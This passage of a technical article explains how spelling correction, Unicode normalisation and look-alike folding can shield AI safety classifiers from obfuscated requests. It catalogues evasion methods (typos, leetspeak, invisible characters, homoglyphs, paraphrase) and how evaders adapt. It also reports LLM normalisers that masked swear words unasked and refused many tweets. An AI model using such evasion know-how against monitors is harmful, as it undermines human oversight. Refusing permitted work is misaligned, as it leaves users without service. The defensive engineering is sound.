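# Spelling correction, stemming and text normalisation in front of safety classifiers

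## What search engines do to a query, and what a safety classifier needs

Text normalisation rewrites text into a standard form so that a computer treats different spellings of a word as the same word. Search engines have relied on it for decades. Before looking up a query, the engine converts capitals to lower case, corrects the spelling and trims word endings. This lets someone who types *albert einstien* find pages about Albert Einstein, and someone who types *theories* find a page that contains only *theory*.

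Companies that run AI assistants have a problem that looks similar. Many of them put a safety classifier in front of the assistant, a model that reads each request and scores whether it asks for something harmful. Users can get past it by obfuscation, which means changing the characters of a request so that the classifier misses it but the assistant still understands it. An obvious remedy is to borrow from search and put a normaliser, which rewrites text into a standard form, ahead of the classifier. Whether this works depends on what engineers designed the search pipeline to do, and for whom.

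### One query, stage by stage

Take the query *Albert Einstien Theories*, which has one misspelling and one plural.

The engine first splits the string into words, here simply at the spaces. Punctuation complicates this because full stops end sentences but also appear inside acronyms. The textbook chapter *Tokens and Terms* recommends handling acronyms consistently, so that a search for *IBM* also finds *I.B.M.* Most queries still work without their punctuation, but a few, such as *C++* and *C#*, lose their meaning.

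The next step is folding. Case folding gives *albert einstien theories*, and accent folding would turn *café* into *cafe*. Both are justified by how people type. Lecture slides for *Introduction to Information Retrieval* give the likely form of users' queries as the most important criterion, and note that users often leave accents out even in languages that have them. But case folding also makes *MIT* the university and *mit*, the German for "with", the same string.

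Then the engine corrects the spelling. In *Spelling correction as an iterative process*, Cucerzan and Brill (2004) used a log of web searches in which *albert einstein* appeared 4,834 times and *albert einstien* 525 times. A corrector of this kind looks for a more frequent string only a few character changes away, so it changes the query to *albert einstein theories*.

The next step is stemming, which uses rules to cut related words to a shared stem. Porter's algorithm, the usual one for English, cuts both *theory* and *theories* to *theori*.

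Finally, the engine looks up *albert*, *einstein* and *theori* in its index, the stored record of which documents contain which words. It finds matches only if it processed the documents the same way. Elastic's *Index and search analysis*, from the documentation of a widely used search engine, gives an example. The sentence "The QUICK brown foxes jumped over the dog!" enters the index as *quick, brown, fox, jump, over, dog*. A search for "Quick fox" becomes *quick, fox*, and both words match, although neither appears in the document as the user typed it. Elastic advises using the same rules for documents and queries in most cases. Spelling correction is the exception in this pipeline, since Cucerzan and Brill's system changes only the query.

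Large engines no longer depend on this pipeline alone. According to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, the company introduced a neural network in 2018 that compares whole queries with whole pages by concept. The older steps are still the ones a builder can separate and run in front of another system.

### Equivalence classes

Each stage sorts strings into equivalence classes, groups whose members the engine treats as identical. Two strings x and y belong to the same class exactly when n(x) = n(y), where n(x) is the normaliser's output for x. In the textbook page *Normalization (equivalence classing of terms)*, a rule that deletes hyphens puts *anti-discriminatory* and *antidiscriminatory* in the same class, so nobody has to list such pairs. The reverse rule is hard to write, because nothing in *antidiscriminatory* shows where a hyphen might go. Obfuscated text presents the same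 difficulty, since deleting extra characters is easy but restoring missing ones requires a guess.

Each stage receives only the output of the one before, so once two different strings have become identical, no later stage can separate them. Deleting full stops causes no obvious problem in *U.S.A.*, but it also turns *C.A.T.* into *cat*. According to another version of the *Introduction to Information Retrieval* slides, Google's top result for *C.A.T.* was about cats rather than the machinery company Caterpillar until a fix in 2011. Stemming can also merge words that should stay separate. Porter's algorithm reduces *operating*, *operative* and *operational* to *oper*, as *Stemming and lemmatization* shows, so a search for *operating system* returns pages that have little to do with computers.

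A more cautious design keeps words as people wrote them and expands the query instead. A search for *windows* can then include *Windows* and *window*, while a search for *window* leaves out the operating system. Equivalence classes cannot do this because they work in both directions. Expansion needs more storage or more processing per query.

Stems in a search index do not need to be real words. *Stemming and lemmatization* notes that the exact stemmed form is unimportant and only the classes of words that share a stem matter. *Theori* is not English, but it works because the search engine stems both the index and the query. A classifier, however, learns from ordinary text, in which *theory* is common and *theori* hardly occurs. Its normaliser must therefore return ordinary spelling, or the builder must train the classifier on text that has been through the same normaliser, which is the closest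 equivalent to normalising the index.

### What a safety classifier is, and how to score one

The crudest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any request that contains a listed string. If *kill* is on the list, the filter blocks a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, but it misses any harmful request that avoids the listed words. A safety classifier learns from labelled examples and assesses the text as a whole. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) describes the types now in use: language models fine-tuned to label requests, models that reason over a written policy, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the assistant's internal activations instead of the text.

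Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token of its output. *TWGuard* (2026) converts this word into a score using the probability p that the model gave it. The score is p if the word was "unsafe" and 1 − p if it was "safe". The operator then sets a threshold and flags anything that scores above it.

These safety classifiers are closer to keyword lists than their design suggests. Karne cites earlier work which found that they still rely on keywords, which is a large part of why respelling one telling word can change the classification.

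Measuring the damage takes a few standard quantities, which *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, uses in their usual form. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

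F1 depends heavily on the proportion of requests that are harmful. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful requests and one harmless one, for an F1 of 0.94. On a set of 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the same classifier still flags 90 harmful requests but also flags 99 harmless ones, and its F1 falls to 0.62.

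Recall means little without a false-positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 64 legitimate clinical questions, a false-positive rate of 6.4%, while ShieldGemma's rate was 1.3%. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate before comparing recall. Karne, for example, sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages.

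### How one letter breaks a word

A tokeniser cuts text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and most language models work on these tokens rather than on letters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokenisers as compressors, which give common words a single token and split rarer words into pieces. The most familiar method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols in a body of text until the vocabulary is full. A typing error as common as *teh* may get its own token this way, but most typing errors do not.

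*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of *young*, which is a single token. With one added letter it becomes *youneg*, which the tokeniser splits into *you* and *neg*, neither of which has anything to do with age. What a classifier learned about the token for *young* no longer applies, because that token is not in the input.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect across five families of tokeniser. With a tenth of the text corrupted, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. They also used the same recipe to train three subword models and a model that reads single characters. Under the same rate of character errors, the character model kept 70% of its normal score on a sentence-similarity task, and the subword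 models kept 49% to 55%. For an equal disturbance of the tokens, removing a word still shifted the representation about three times as much as respelling one, so token counts are only part of the explanation. The errors in these tests were random, but someone choosing where to put them could target only the words that matter.

A person reads *youneg* as *young* without much trouble, and language models have a comparable ability. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) put typing errors into ordinary words and examined the internal state of Llama 2, a model from 2023, at the last piece of each broken word. At the best layer, that state was closest to the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases. When they split words into pieces without misspelling them, the figure was over 80%. The 40% rate is modest, but it comes from a small, old model, and a model may well follow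 a sentence without restoring every word in it.

Obfuscation works only if the assistant handles altered text better than its safety classifier does. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) show in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors are enough to create this gap. They changed an average of 3.3 characters per message, mostly near the end, using neighbouring-key typos, stray capitals and wrong punctuation. In a wider check on three assistant models, a judge model found the intent unchanged in 94.6% of altered messages. But the recall of a probe for malicious prompts fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate.

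Part of that loss comes from the probe's design. A typing error sharply changed the model's internal state at the affected token, and most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. This probe read only the last token of the message, which was close to the errors. Probes that pooled the whole message lost half a point or less. When David and colleagues put an error into every second word, even the sturdier pooled probes lost nearly four points.

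### Families of obfuscation

It is more useful to group character changes by kind than to collect individual tricks. With *young* as the example, the obfuscation families are these:

- Typing errors: letters added, dropped, swapped or mistyped, as in *youneg*.
- Digits for letters, or leetspeak: digits or symbols that resemble the letters they replace, as in *y0ung*.
- Split or repeated letters: *y o u n g*, or *yooooung*.
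- Invisible characters: *young* with a zero-width space stored between two letters, which the screen does not show.
- Look-alikes: *young* with a Cyrillic о for the Latin one, the same to the eye but a different code to the computer.
- Mixed scripts: more than one alphabet in a word or sentence, whether or not the letters look alike, as in *youнг*.

A normaliser can make a classifier much more robust to known families of attack. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, has one that replaces look-alike characters, closes up spaced letters, collapses repeats and reverses leetspeak. Its developers ran six kinds of attack on 520 prompts. The attacks changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions without the normaliser and 3.0% with it, and the look-alike attack no longer changed any. The developers call the test "a partly closed loop" because they generated the attacks themselves, from families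 they already knew. It doesn't show how the normaliser would perform against an attacker who watches what gets through and adapts.

Other disguises, such as paraphrase, leave no damaged characters to repair, so even a perfect spelling corrector would return them unchanged. Karne prepared three wordings of each of 647 harmful requests, from indirect to blunt, and used both judge models and people to verify that the intent stayed the same. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones.

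Normalisation doesn't help with translation either, because correct French is already in standard form. The classifier itself has to be able to handle French. A cipher changes the characters so thoroughly that the result is no longer close to any word, and recovering the text means finding the rule behind it. Normalisation can still undo some encodings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the attacks that beat layered defences around GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in a 2024 competition, and recommends decoding numeric character codes and rejoining split words during normalisation. That is sensible for an encoding the builder expects, but a decoder for one scheme doesn't handle others, and the same classification places attacks on meaning beyond the reach of normalisation.

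### Searchers and evaders

Spelling correction works well in search because searchers want the engine to understand them. Google reports that one query in ten contains a misspelling, and attributes these to typing slips and guesses at difficult words. Both kinds of mistake recur. Of 635,199 searches for Britney Spears that Google recorded over three months, 77% had the name right, according to The Independent's *Brotney or Buttney?*; another 40,134 had *Brittany* and 36,315 had *Brittney*. Google says many misspellings occur only once, but even these tend to follow a pattern, such as hitting a neighbouring key.

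Cucerzan and Brill based their method on such regularities. In their query log, the correct spelling was usually the most frequent, and misspellings that were easier to correct were more common than harder ones. A corrector can therefore move from a bad spelling to a better one in several small steps. Theirs got from *anol scwartegger* to *arnold schwarzenegger* in three.

Someone evading a filter has every reason to break the pattern. The corrector has probably learned to fix errors that are common in the logs, so an evader does better with an error so unusual that the corrector leaves it unchanged, or one that it "repairs" into a different, innocent word. Cucerzan and Brill had to guard against accidents of the second kind, such as *log wood* becoming *dog food*. A searcher who gets results for dog food notices and types the query again, but an evader has succeeded if the corrector turns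 a telling word into a harmless one.

Google also learns from how users respond when it suggests a spelling with "did you mean", or corrects a query automatically and lets them return to the original. Users don't volunteer this feedback when the correction runs in front of a safety classifier. Instead, an evader can see whether a request got through and use that to choose the next spelling.

The evader's one constraint is that the assistant must still be able to read the request. The builder can't treat every odd spelling as a sign of bad intent, because that would flag an enormous number of ordinary people. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. A normaliser in front of a safety classifier also has to miss fewer misspellings than a search engine does. Repairing 95 misspellings in 100 is enough for nearly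 everyone who uses a search engine, but it leaves an evader five that work, and someone who keeps trying needs to find only one of them to get past the classifier.

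## Removing invisible characters and look-alikes, and handling mixed scripts

Someone can disguise a word by replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike or inserting a zero-width space. The word still looks correctly spelled on screen, but its stored characters are wrong. A developer can repair such text with rules, one character at a time, before any spelling corrector runs. Most of these rules come from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that computers use to encode writing.

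### Code points and the four normalisation forms

Unicode gives every character a number, its code point. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) puts the number of possible code points at slightly more than a million. Latin o is U+006F and Cyrillic о is U+043E, where the digits after "U+" are hexadecimal. A tokeniser works from these numbers, not shapes, so a classifier's input doesn't show that the two letters look alike.

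The word *poison* normally has six code points. If someone types it with a full-width p (a wide letter that lines up with Chinese and Japanese characters), a Cyrillic о as the second letter and a zero-width space after the *s*, it has seven, and no single operation restores the original six.

| Stage | Code points (each after "U+") |
|---|---|
| As typed | FF50 043E 0069 0073 200B 006F 006E |
| After NFKC | 0070 043E 0069 0073 200B 006F 006E |
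| After removal of invisible characters | 0070 043E 0069 0073 006F 006E |
| After look-alike folding | 0070 006F 0069 0073 006F 006E |

NFKC is one of four normalisation forms in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), or Standard Annex 15. The forms exist because Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. Å can be a single code point, U+00C5, or an A followed by a combining ring, U+0041 U+030A. The annex calls such pairs canonically equivalent, meaning they are the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser. It links characters that share an identity but may look or behave differently, such as the full-width p and the ordinary p, the ligature ﬁ and the letters *fi*, or a superscript 5 and a plain 5.

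NFD and NFC deal only with canonical equivalence. NFD stores an accented letter as a base letter followed by its accents, while NFC stores it as one character where possible. NFKD and NFKC do the same, but also replace compatibility variants with ordinary characters. The algorithm first splits every character as far as the standard's tables allow, then sorts any accents into a fixed order. NFC and NFKC then rejoin letters and accents wherever a combined character exists. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, gives the example of the Gothic-style mathematical letter 𝔗, which NFD and NFC leave unchanged but NFKD and NFKC turn into a plain T.

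The full-width p is also a compatibility variant, so NFKC converts it to an ordinary p, but NFC does not. Cyrillic о is a different letter from Latin o, with neither canonical nor compatibility equivalence between them, so all four Unicode normalisation forms leave it unchanged. They also leave the zero-width space unchanged, since it has no ordinary counterpart.

NFKC never alters text that contains only ASCII characters (the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation of a basic English keyboard), so most English requests pass through it unchanged. Its results also stay the same between Unicode versions, as long as both include the characters concerned. Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, because an accent at the start of the second can combine with the letter at the end of the first. A system that receives a message in pieces should therefore assemble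 it before normalising.

The annex warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase some distinctions that carry meaning. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, and 1¼ into something that reads as 11/4. Either change would alter the meaning of a question about a dose or a concentration. *Data interference* (2025), a study of emoji and look-alikes in linguists' text collections, still adopts NFKC, but notes that the original characters can be kept in the markup. The builder of a safety classifier can similarly store the original request alongside the normalised copy.

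None of the four Unicode normalisation forms folds case, so this is a separate step. It is complicated by letters such as German ß, which folds to *ss*, and by Turkish, which pairs the capital I with a dotless ı. Keyword lists need case folding, but most classifiers do better without it because they learned from text with ordinary capitals. *Adversarial-Text Defense*, by the developers of the open-source text-cleaning library translit, reports that a pipeline that preserved case fully restored a classifier's accuracy on disguised text, while a version that folded case lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on models that distinguish capitals.

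### Characters that do not show

The usual way to remove invisible characters is to delete every character in one of Unicode's classes. The AI-text detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) deletes every "format character", a category that includes zero-width characters and the marks that control writing direction. Unicode's security standard uses an overlapping class, the characters that software may ignore when it displays text.

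Neither class includes the old control codes. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 262,258 reports of phishing emails from a website on Bitcoin fraud and found the control characters U+0001 to U+0005 among those used to disguise text. A builder has to remove such characters separately, while keeping tabs and line breaks.

The normaliser must delete an invisible character, because replacing it with a space would turn the example into *pois on*, which still disguises the word. According to translit's developers, Unidecode, a popular library for converting text to ASCII, turns invisible characters into visible ones, which significantly lowered classifiers' accuracy. In a test on AI-text detectors in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) deleted zero-width characters and restored 97% of the affected documents byte for byte. The rest differed only because NFKC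 had changed something in the original.

That test was in English, where zero-width characters inside words serve no purpose, but some other languages need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Technical Standard 39, gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner, which stops two neighbouring letters from connecting, and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for *eyewitness* is wrong without its non-joiner, and *Sri Lanka* in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to display its first syllable properly. A joiner also combines the emoji for a woman and a laptop into a single picture of a woman who works in technology, and deleting it leaves two separate emoji.

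A builder can borrow the standard's rules for usernames and similar identifiers. They allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. They also allow a joiner or non-joiner after a virama, the sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts, if suitable letters surround it. Latin letters do not connect and have no virama, so the rules never allow either character inside an English word, and the normaliser can delete both there. The rules do not cover emoji, which need their own exception. They are also imperfect, because most of the Tamil sequences they allow look the same with or without the joiner, according to the Consortium.

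Someone can stack a dozen combining marks, such as accents, on one letter. Stripping all accents, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* does, is the quickest fix, but it also turns Russian й into и, a different letter. A normaliser could instead trim only the runs that Technical Standard 39 suggests rejecting, which are those with more than four such marks or the same mark twice in a row.

### Look-alike tables and skeletons

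No normalisation form connects Cyrillic о with Latin o, so the builder needs a table that does. Unicode's is a file called confusables.txt, which gives each listed character a prototype, the agreed representative of everything that looks like it. Technical Standard 39 uses the file to compute what it calls the skeleton of a string:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the characters that software may ignore in display.
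3. Replace every character with its prototype. A character without an entry stands for itself.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The full procedure first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them, which matters for text containing Hebrew or Arabic. Two strings are confusable exactly when their skeletons are identical. For example, *paypal* in Latin letters and *pаypаl* with two Cyrillic *а*s have the same skeleton, so a website can refuse the second as a username if someone already holds the first.

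This mapping was designed for comparing strings, and its output is hard to read. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lower-case L, so *page 11* becomes *page ll*. The table also has to put each character in a single group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three share a prototype, even if nobody would confuse A with C. The standard describes the output as a hodgepodge of scripts and says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

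A keyword list can still use skeletons safely, because the builder can compute them for the listed words as well as for the request, just as a search index stems both documents and queries. But to a classifier that learned from ordinary English, the skeleton *page ll* is as unfamiliar as the stem *theori*. The classifier needs a table that returns normal text, without entries such as the one that changes the digit 1 to the letter l.

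Shill and Nandi measured the trade-off in how much to leave out of a look-alike table. They compared a table of 47 hand-picked pairs, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek, with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's file that map to an ASCII character. On RAID, a collection of human and machine-written documents, the small table reversed 99.3% of the substituted characters and the large one 99.9%. But the large table also changed 15.3% of untampered documents, compared with 2.8% for the small one. It raised false alarms on clean human text for four of nine detectors, while the small table raised none.

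The small table succeeded partly because it covers the characters that RAID's attack uses. On DetectRL, a second collection with a different attack, it reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while Unicode's list reversed 98.0% and rewrote 2.0% of clean documents. A short table therefore changes little clean text, but it works well only against substitutions its makers expected. Builders who want something between the two could start with intentional.txt, a stricter Unicode list, which *Stringalign* describes as characters that are often identical in typefaces with a harmonised design.

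### The order of the stages

The order of the stages can change the result. NFKC turns ſ, the long s of old printed books, into *s*, while Unicode's look-alike table turns it into *f*, which it resembles. The old spelling *ſalt* therefore becomes *salt* if NFKC runs first and *falt* if the table is applied first. The blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, reports 31 such conflicts among the table's about 6,565 entries.

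It is usually better to run NFKC before the look-alike table. NFKC maps characters by identity and the table maps them by appearance, and when the two disagree, identity is more likely to give the intended word. NFKC can also produce characters that the table can then fold. For example, it reduces the mathematical bold Greek omicron to an ordinary Greek omicron, which the table can fold into Latin o. A short table that ran first might have no entry for the bold version.

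Look-alike folding should come before case folding, because letters that match as capitals may not match in lower case. Cyrillic В looks just like Latin B, but its lower-case form is в. If the normaliser lower-cases *Вank* first, it gets *вank*, which no longer looks like *bank*. Capital I is an exception, because Unicode's list folds its look-alikes into a lower-case L, so *Іron* with a Cyrillic first letter becomes *lron*. Shill and Nandi's small table maps the Greek version to a capital I instead, which is another reason to edit Unicode's list before using it on text for a classifier.

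NFKC should run again at the end, because the earlier steps can leave a letter and an accent that Unicode can combine into one character. For example, Unicode has no single character for a Cyrillic а with an acute accent, so the first NFKC pass leaves the letter and the combining accent as two code points. Folding look-alikes then changes the Cyrillic а to a Latin a, which a second pass combines with the accent into á. A second pass is also needed after deleting an invisible character that separated a letter from its accent.

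This gives a simple test for the whole pipeline. If n(x) is the normaliser's output, as before, then n(n(x)) should equal n(x) for every text, a property called idempotence. If a second pass changes anything, the first pass left part of a disguise in the text that the classifier read. A request that passes through two services, each with its own copy of the normaliser, will then differ from one that passes through only one, which makes logs hard to compare. A builder can test this by running the normaliser twice over a large sample of clean and altered text and looking at every difference. The test is worth doing even with official data, because versions of Unicode's look-alike table before 7.0 failed it in some cases.

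Other orders of these steps can also pass the idempotence test. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes its pipeline as idempotent, though it folds look-alikes before applying any Unicode normalisation form. Its look-alike table already includes full-width and stylised letters, so it relies less on NFKC to convert them first.

### When the text really is in another script

Millions of people use Cyrillic letters because they are writing Russian, Ukrainian or Bulgarian, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the letters are there to deceive. The Russian word *сор* means litter, but each of its three letters has a Latin look-alike, so folding turns it into *cop* and a sentence about sweeping a floor appears to mention the police. Most words become nonsense instead. The documentation of translit includes a warning against using look-alike folding on genuine Russian, with an example of its own filter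 turning *Москва* (Moscow) into *mocĸвa*. Translit's developers also report that folding Cyrillic text towards Latin reduced a classifier trained on Cyrillic to nearly chance level.

A builder can limit the damage by folding only inside words that mix scripts, or by flagging such words without rewriting them.

| Text | Fold everything | Fold only inside mixed-script words | Flag mixed-script words |
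|---|---|---|---|
| *pоison*, with a Cyrillic о | *poison* | *poison* | Flagged, but still disguised |
| *сор*, in a Russian sentence | *cop* | Unchanged | Not flagged |
| *ѕсоре*, all Cyrillic, in an English sentence | *scope* | Unchanged, so missed | Missed |
| *Ωmega*, as a brand name | Unchanged, as no Latin letter looks like Ω | Unchanged | Flagged wrongly |

Both narrower policies need a way to tell when a word mixes scripts. Under Technical Standard 39, a word is mixed if its characters have no script in common. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, so *Circ1e* passes as pure Latin. Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries count as one writing system when they occur together, because ordinary Japanese needs all three. Styled mathematical letters also count as belonging to every script, so a word made of these and one Cyrillic letter would pass as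 pure Cyrillic. Running NFKC before the test prevents this.

Checking for mixed scripts word by word causes fewer false alarms than checking whole messages. Many bilingual people switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and a Russian message that mentions an *iPhone* mixes scripts even though none of its individual words does. Some ordinary words do mix scripts, such as *Tシャツ*, the Japanese for T-shirt, which begins with a Latin T. One of the standard's graded restriction levels, "moderately restrictive", accepts Latin together with any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, which have the most obvious Latin look-alikes. A normaliser that follows this level would leave *Tシャツ* alone and still examine *pоison*, which contains a Cyrillic о.

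Flagging preserves the original text, but the classifier still has to read the disguised word. The flag is also weak evidence of deliberate disguise. The standard's examples of names that mix scripts for style include *Toys-Я-Us* and *HλLF-LIFE*, and people who switch between two keyboard layouts occasionally type a letter from the wrong one. The flag therefore makes more sense as an input to the classifier than as a reason to block the text.

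Folding look-alikes only within mixed-script words repairs most disguises and leaves *сор* unchanged, but it misses words like *ѕсоре*, in which every letter is Cyrillic. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) lists 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words, drawn from 1,000 offensive tweets that contained look-alikes. In 172 of those spellings (7%), every character was a look-alike. Some of the 172 may combine Cyrillic with Greek, which a check for mixed scripts would catch, so 7% is an upper limit on the proportion missed for this reason in that sample.

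The surrounding words can help resolve the remaining cases. Technical Standard 39 discusses a Cyrillic imitation of *circle*, which would be suspicious in a web address ending in .com but not in a Russian one ending in .рф. By the same reasoning, a normaliser could convert an all-Cyrillic word to Latin letters if every letter has a Latin look-alike and the rest of the sentence is English, but leave it unchanged in a Russian sentence. *Сор* on its own remains ambiguous.

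The script that look-alikes are folded into should also depend on context. Someone who writes in Russian can disguise a word by inserting Latin letters, and a normaliser that always folds towards Latin would replace more of the word's Cyrillic letters, making it harder to recognise. The translit library lets the caller choose Cyrillic as the target, and its developers advise folding towards the dominant script of the text.

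These steps don't change transliterated writing, in which people spell one language in another's alphabet, such as *privet* for the Russian *привет* ("hello"). Every letter in *privet* is plain Latin, so the normaliser leaves the word as it is. That is correct, because many people normally type this way, but it means the classifier must have learned transliterated spellings.

### How much each method recovers

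Developers often use a transliteration library instead of a look-alike table because it also turns Cyrillic into Latin letters, but it matches letters by sound rather than appearance. Cyrillic р sounds like *r* and с sounds like *s*, so *сat* with a Cyrillic first letter becomes *sat*, where a look-alike table would give *cat*. Transliteration works better for genuine Russian, since it turns *сор* into *sor*, which is the right word in Latin letters. The harshest clean-up is to delete everything outside ASCII, which erases a Russian greeting entirely.

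Cooper and colleagues compared several of these methods on 700 real tweets, for which people had written out the intended text. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means identical, to measure how close each method's output came to that text. They then ran four hate-speech classifiers, none of them trained on these tweets, on the output. The last column below shows the classifiers' average F1 score.

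| Method | Similarity to the intended text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| NFC | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| NFKD | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Unidecode (transliteration) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| cyrtranslit (transliteration) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to replace look-alikes | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to replace look-alikes | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Human normalisation | – | 0.66 |

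The Unicode normalisation forms recovered nothing, as expected from their definitions. NFC hardly changes these tweets, so its lower F1 suggests that differences of that size mean little in this test. The transliteration libraries brought the text noticeably closer to the original but barely helped the classifiers. This is probably because Cyrillic а, о and е sound like the Latin letters they resemble, but many other look-alikes don't. Transliteration therefore corrects some letters and gets others wrong, so the word is still misspelled when it reaches a subword model. Figures from translit's developers are consistent with this, as transliteration restored only about half of their disguised inputs exactly. They report 100% for their own look-alike table, but they tested it on only 36 pairs, all taken from the Unicode list on which they based the table.

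The two language models did better, and newer ones would probably do better still. Unlike a lookup table, however, both sometimes replaced swear words with asterisks without being asked, which hid the words most useful to a hate-speech classifier. With some sets of examples in the prompt, Llama also refused to process more than a tenth of the tweets, and with the worst set it refused 95%.

Cooper and colleagues did not test a look-alike table, but Lee and colleagues tried one on their phishing emails. They used SimChar, which comes from *ShamFinder* (2019), a project to detect imitation web addresses. SimChar restored 55% of the words correctly in sentences that real senders had disguised, and 35% in a larger set that mixed these with artificially altered sentences. (The translit documentation quotes the lower figure as the result for real phishing.) SimChar is a weak example of a look-alike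 table. The *ShamFinder* researchers acknowledge that their volunteers judged characters in isolation and that other fonts might give different results.

*Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (Adjei and Ayivor, 2025) tests how the completeness of a normaliser's look-alike table affects fraud detection. The normaliser goes through each email character by character, replacing anything in the table and dropping anything on a list of invisible characters. One classifier caught 50.7% of the disguised fraudulent emails with an empty table, 73.9% with a small one and 93.1% with the full one. A second classifier, which counts words, scored about 99% with every table. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the legitimate emails came mostly from Enron around 2001 and GPT-4 wrote the fraudulent ones. The classifier could have separated them by style without relying on the disguised words.

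Safety classifiers have had less testing. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) presented a normaliser from Meta that needs fewer resources than retraining, and reported that it restored normal performance on attacked content. In *Baszta*'s test, look-alikes changed 5.5% of decisions before folding and none after it.

Attackers can use look-alikes that are missing from a developer's table. In the tweets that Cooper and colleagues studied, previously unseen look-alikes turned up every year from 2009 to 2022. A neural network in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* found more than 8,000 look-alikes, and translit's developers calculate that about 89% of those that imitate letters are missing from Unicode's list. Some of the 8,000 may look too different from the originals to fool anyone, but an evader only needs characters that the assistant can still read.

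Adding more entries has a limit, because some characters can stand for more than one letter or digit. In *OCR-Assisted Masked BERT for Homoglyph Restoration towards Multiple Phishing Text Downstream Tasks*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) give the example of a round shape that may be the letter o or a zero, depending on the neighbouring characters. They used text-recognition software to guess each character from its image, then a character-level language model to revise the guesses in context. The method restored 95% of words in real phishing emails before training on any disguised text, and over 99% afterwards. The image step makes errors, such as reading ß as K, and the researchers did not measure how long the process takes.

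Cooper and colleagues tried to do without the table. They replaced every non-Latin character in a tweet with an underscore and had a language model fill in the blanks, so the method didn't depend on anyone having seen the look-alike before. With GPT-4o-mini, this gave an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.65 when the model was given the original characters. The method worked poorly on hashtags, where an underscore can also stand for a space, and on words made entirely of look-alikes, which became nothing but underscores.

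## Reversing digits for letters, split words and repeated letters

Some disguises use only ordinary keyboard characters, as in *l3mon*, *l e m o n* and *lemooon*. Unicode's tables don't help with these, because every character is what it appears to be. A normaliser can undo such changes with a few short rules, but digits, spaces and double letters also have proper uses, so each rule involves a guess.

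| Text | Rule | Output | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f1at* | Read 1 as i | *fiat* | *flat* |
| *MP3* | Read 3 as e | *MPe* | *MP3*, as written |
| *n o w h e r e* | Join single letters | *nowhere* | *now here* |
| *goood* | Cut repeats to one letter | *god* | *good* |

### Digits for letters

Systems usually reverse leetspeak with a table that gives each digit or symbol one letter. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting abuse in gaming chat, reads 1 as i, 3 as e, 4 as a, 5 as s and 7 as t. But people who write leetspeak use 1 for both i and l, and the table in *Broken-Token* (2025), which describes a filter for disguised prompts, turns both letters into 1. *Ta11* therefore has four possible readings, and two of them, *tail* and *tall*, are common words.

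Some digits are meant as digits, and a normaliser that applies the table everywhere turns *4 eggs* into *a eggs*. Limiting the table to digits that share a word with letters prevents this error, but *MP3* still becomes *MPe* and *5th* becomes *sth*. A safer rule accepts a change only if it produces a dictionary word, which turns *l3mon* into *lemon* and leaves *MP3* unchanged. However, this rule misses disguised names and slang that aren't in the dictionary.

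### Split words

The normaliser from Meta that Bitton and colleagues built has an explicit procedure for punctuation inserted into words:

1. Split the text at spaces.
2. Count the punctuation marks inside each piece, ignoring any at its start or end.
3. If there are fewer than a set number, or the piece resembles a web address, leave it unchanged.
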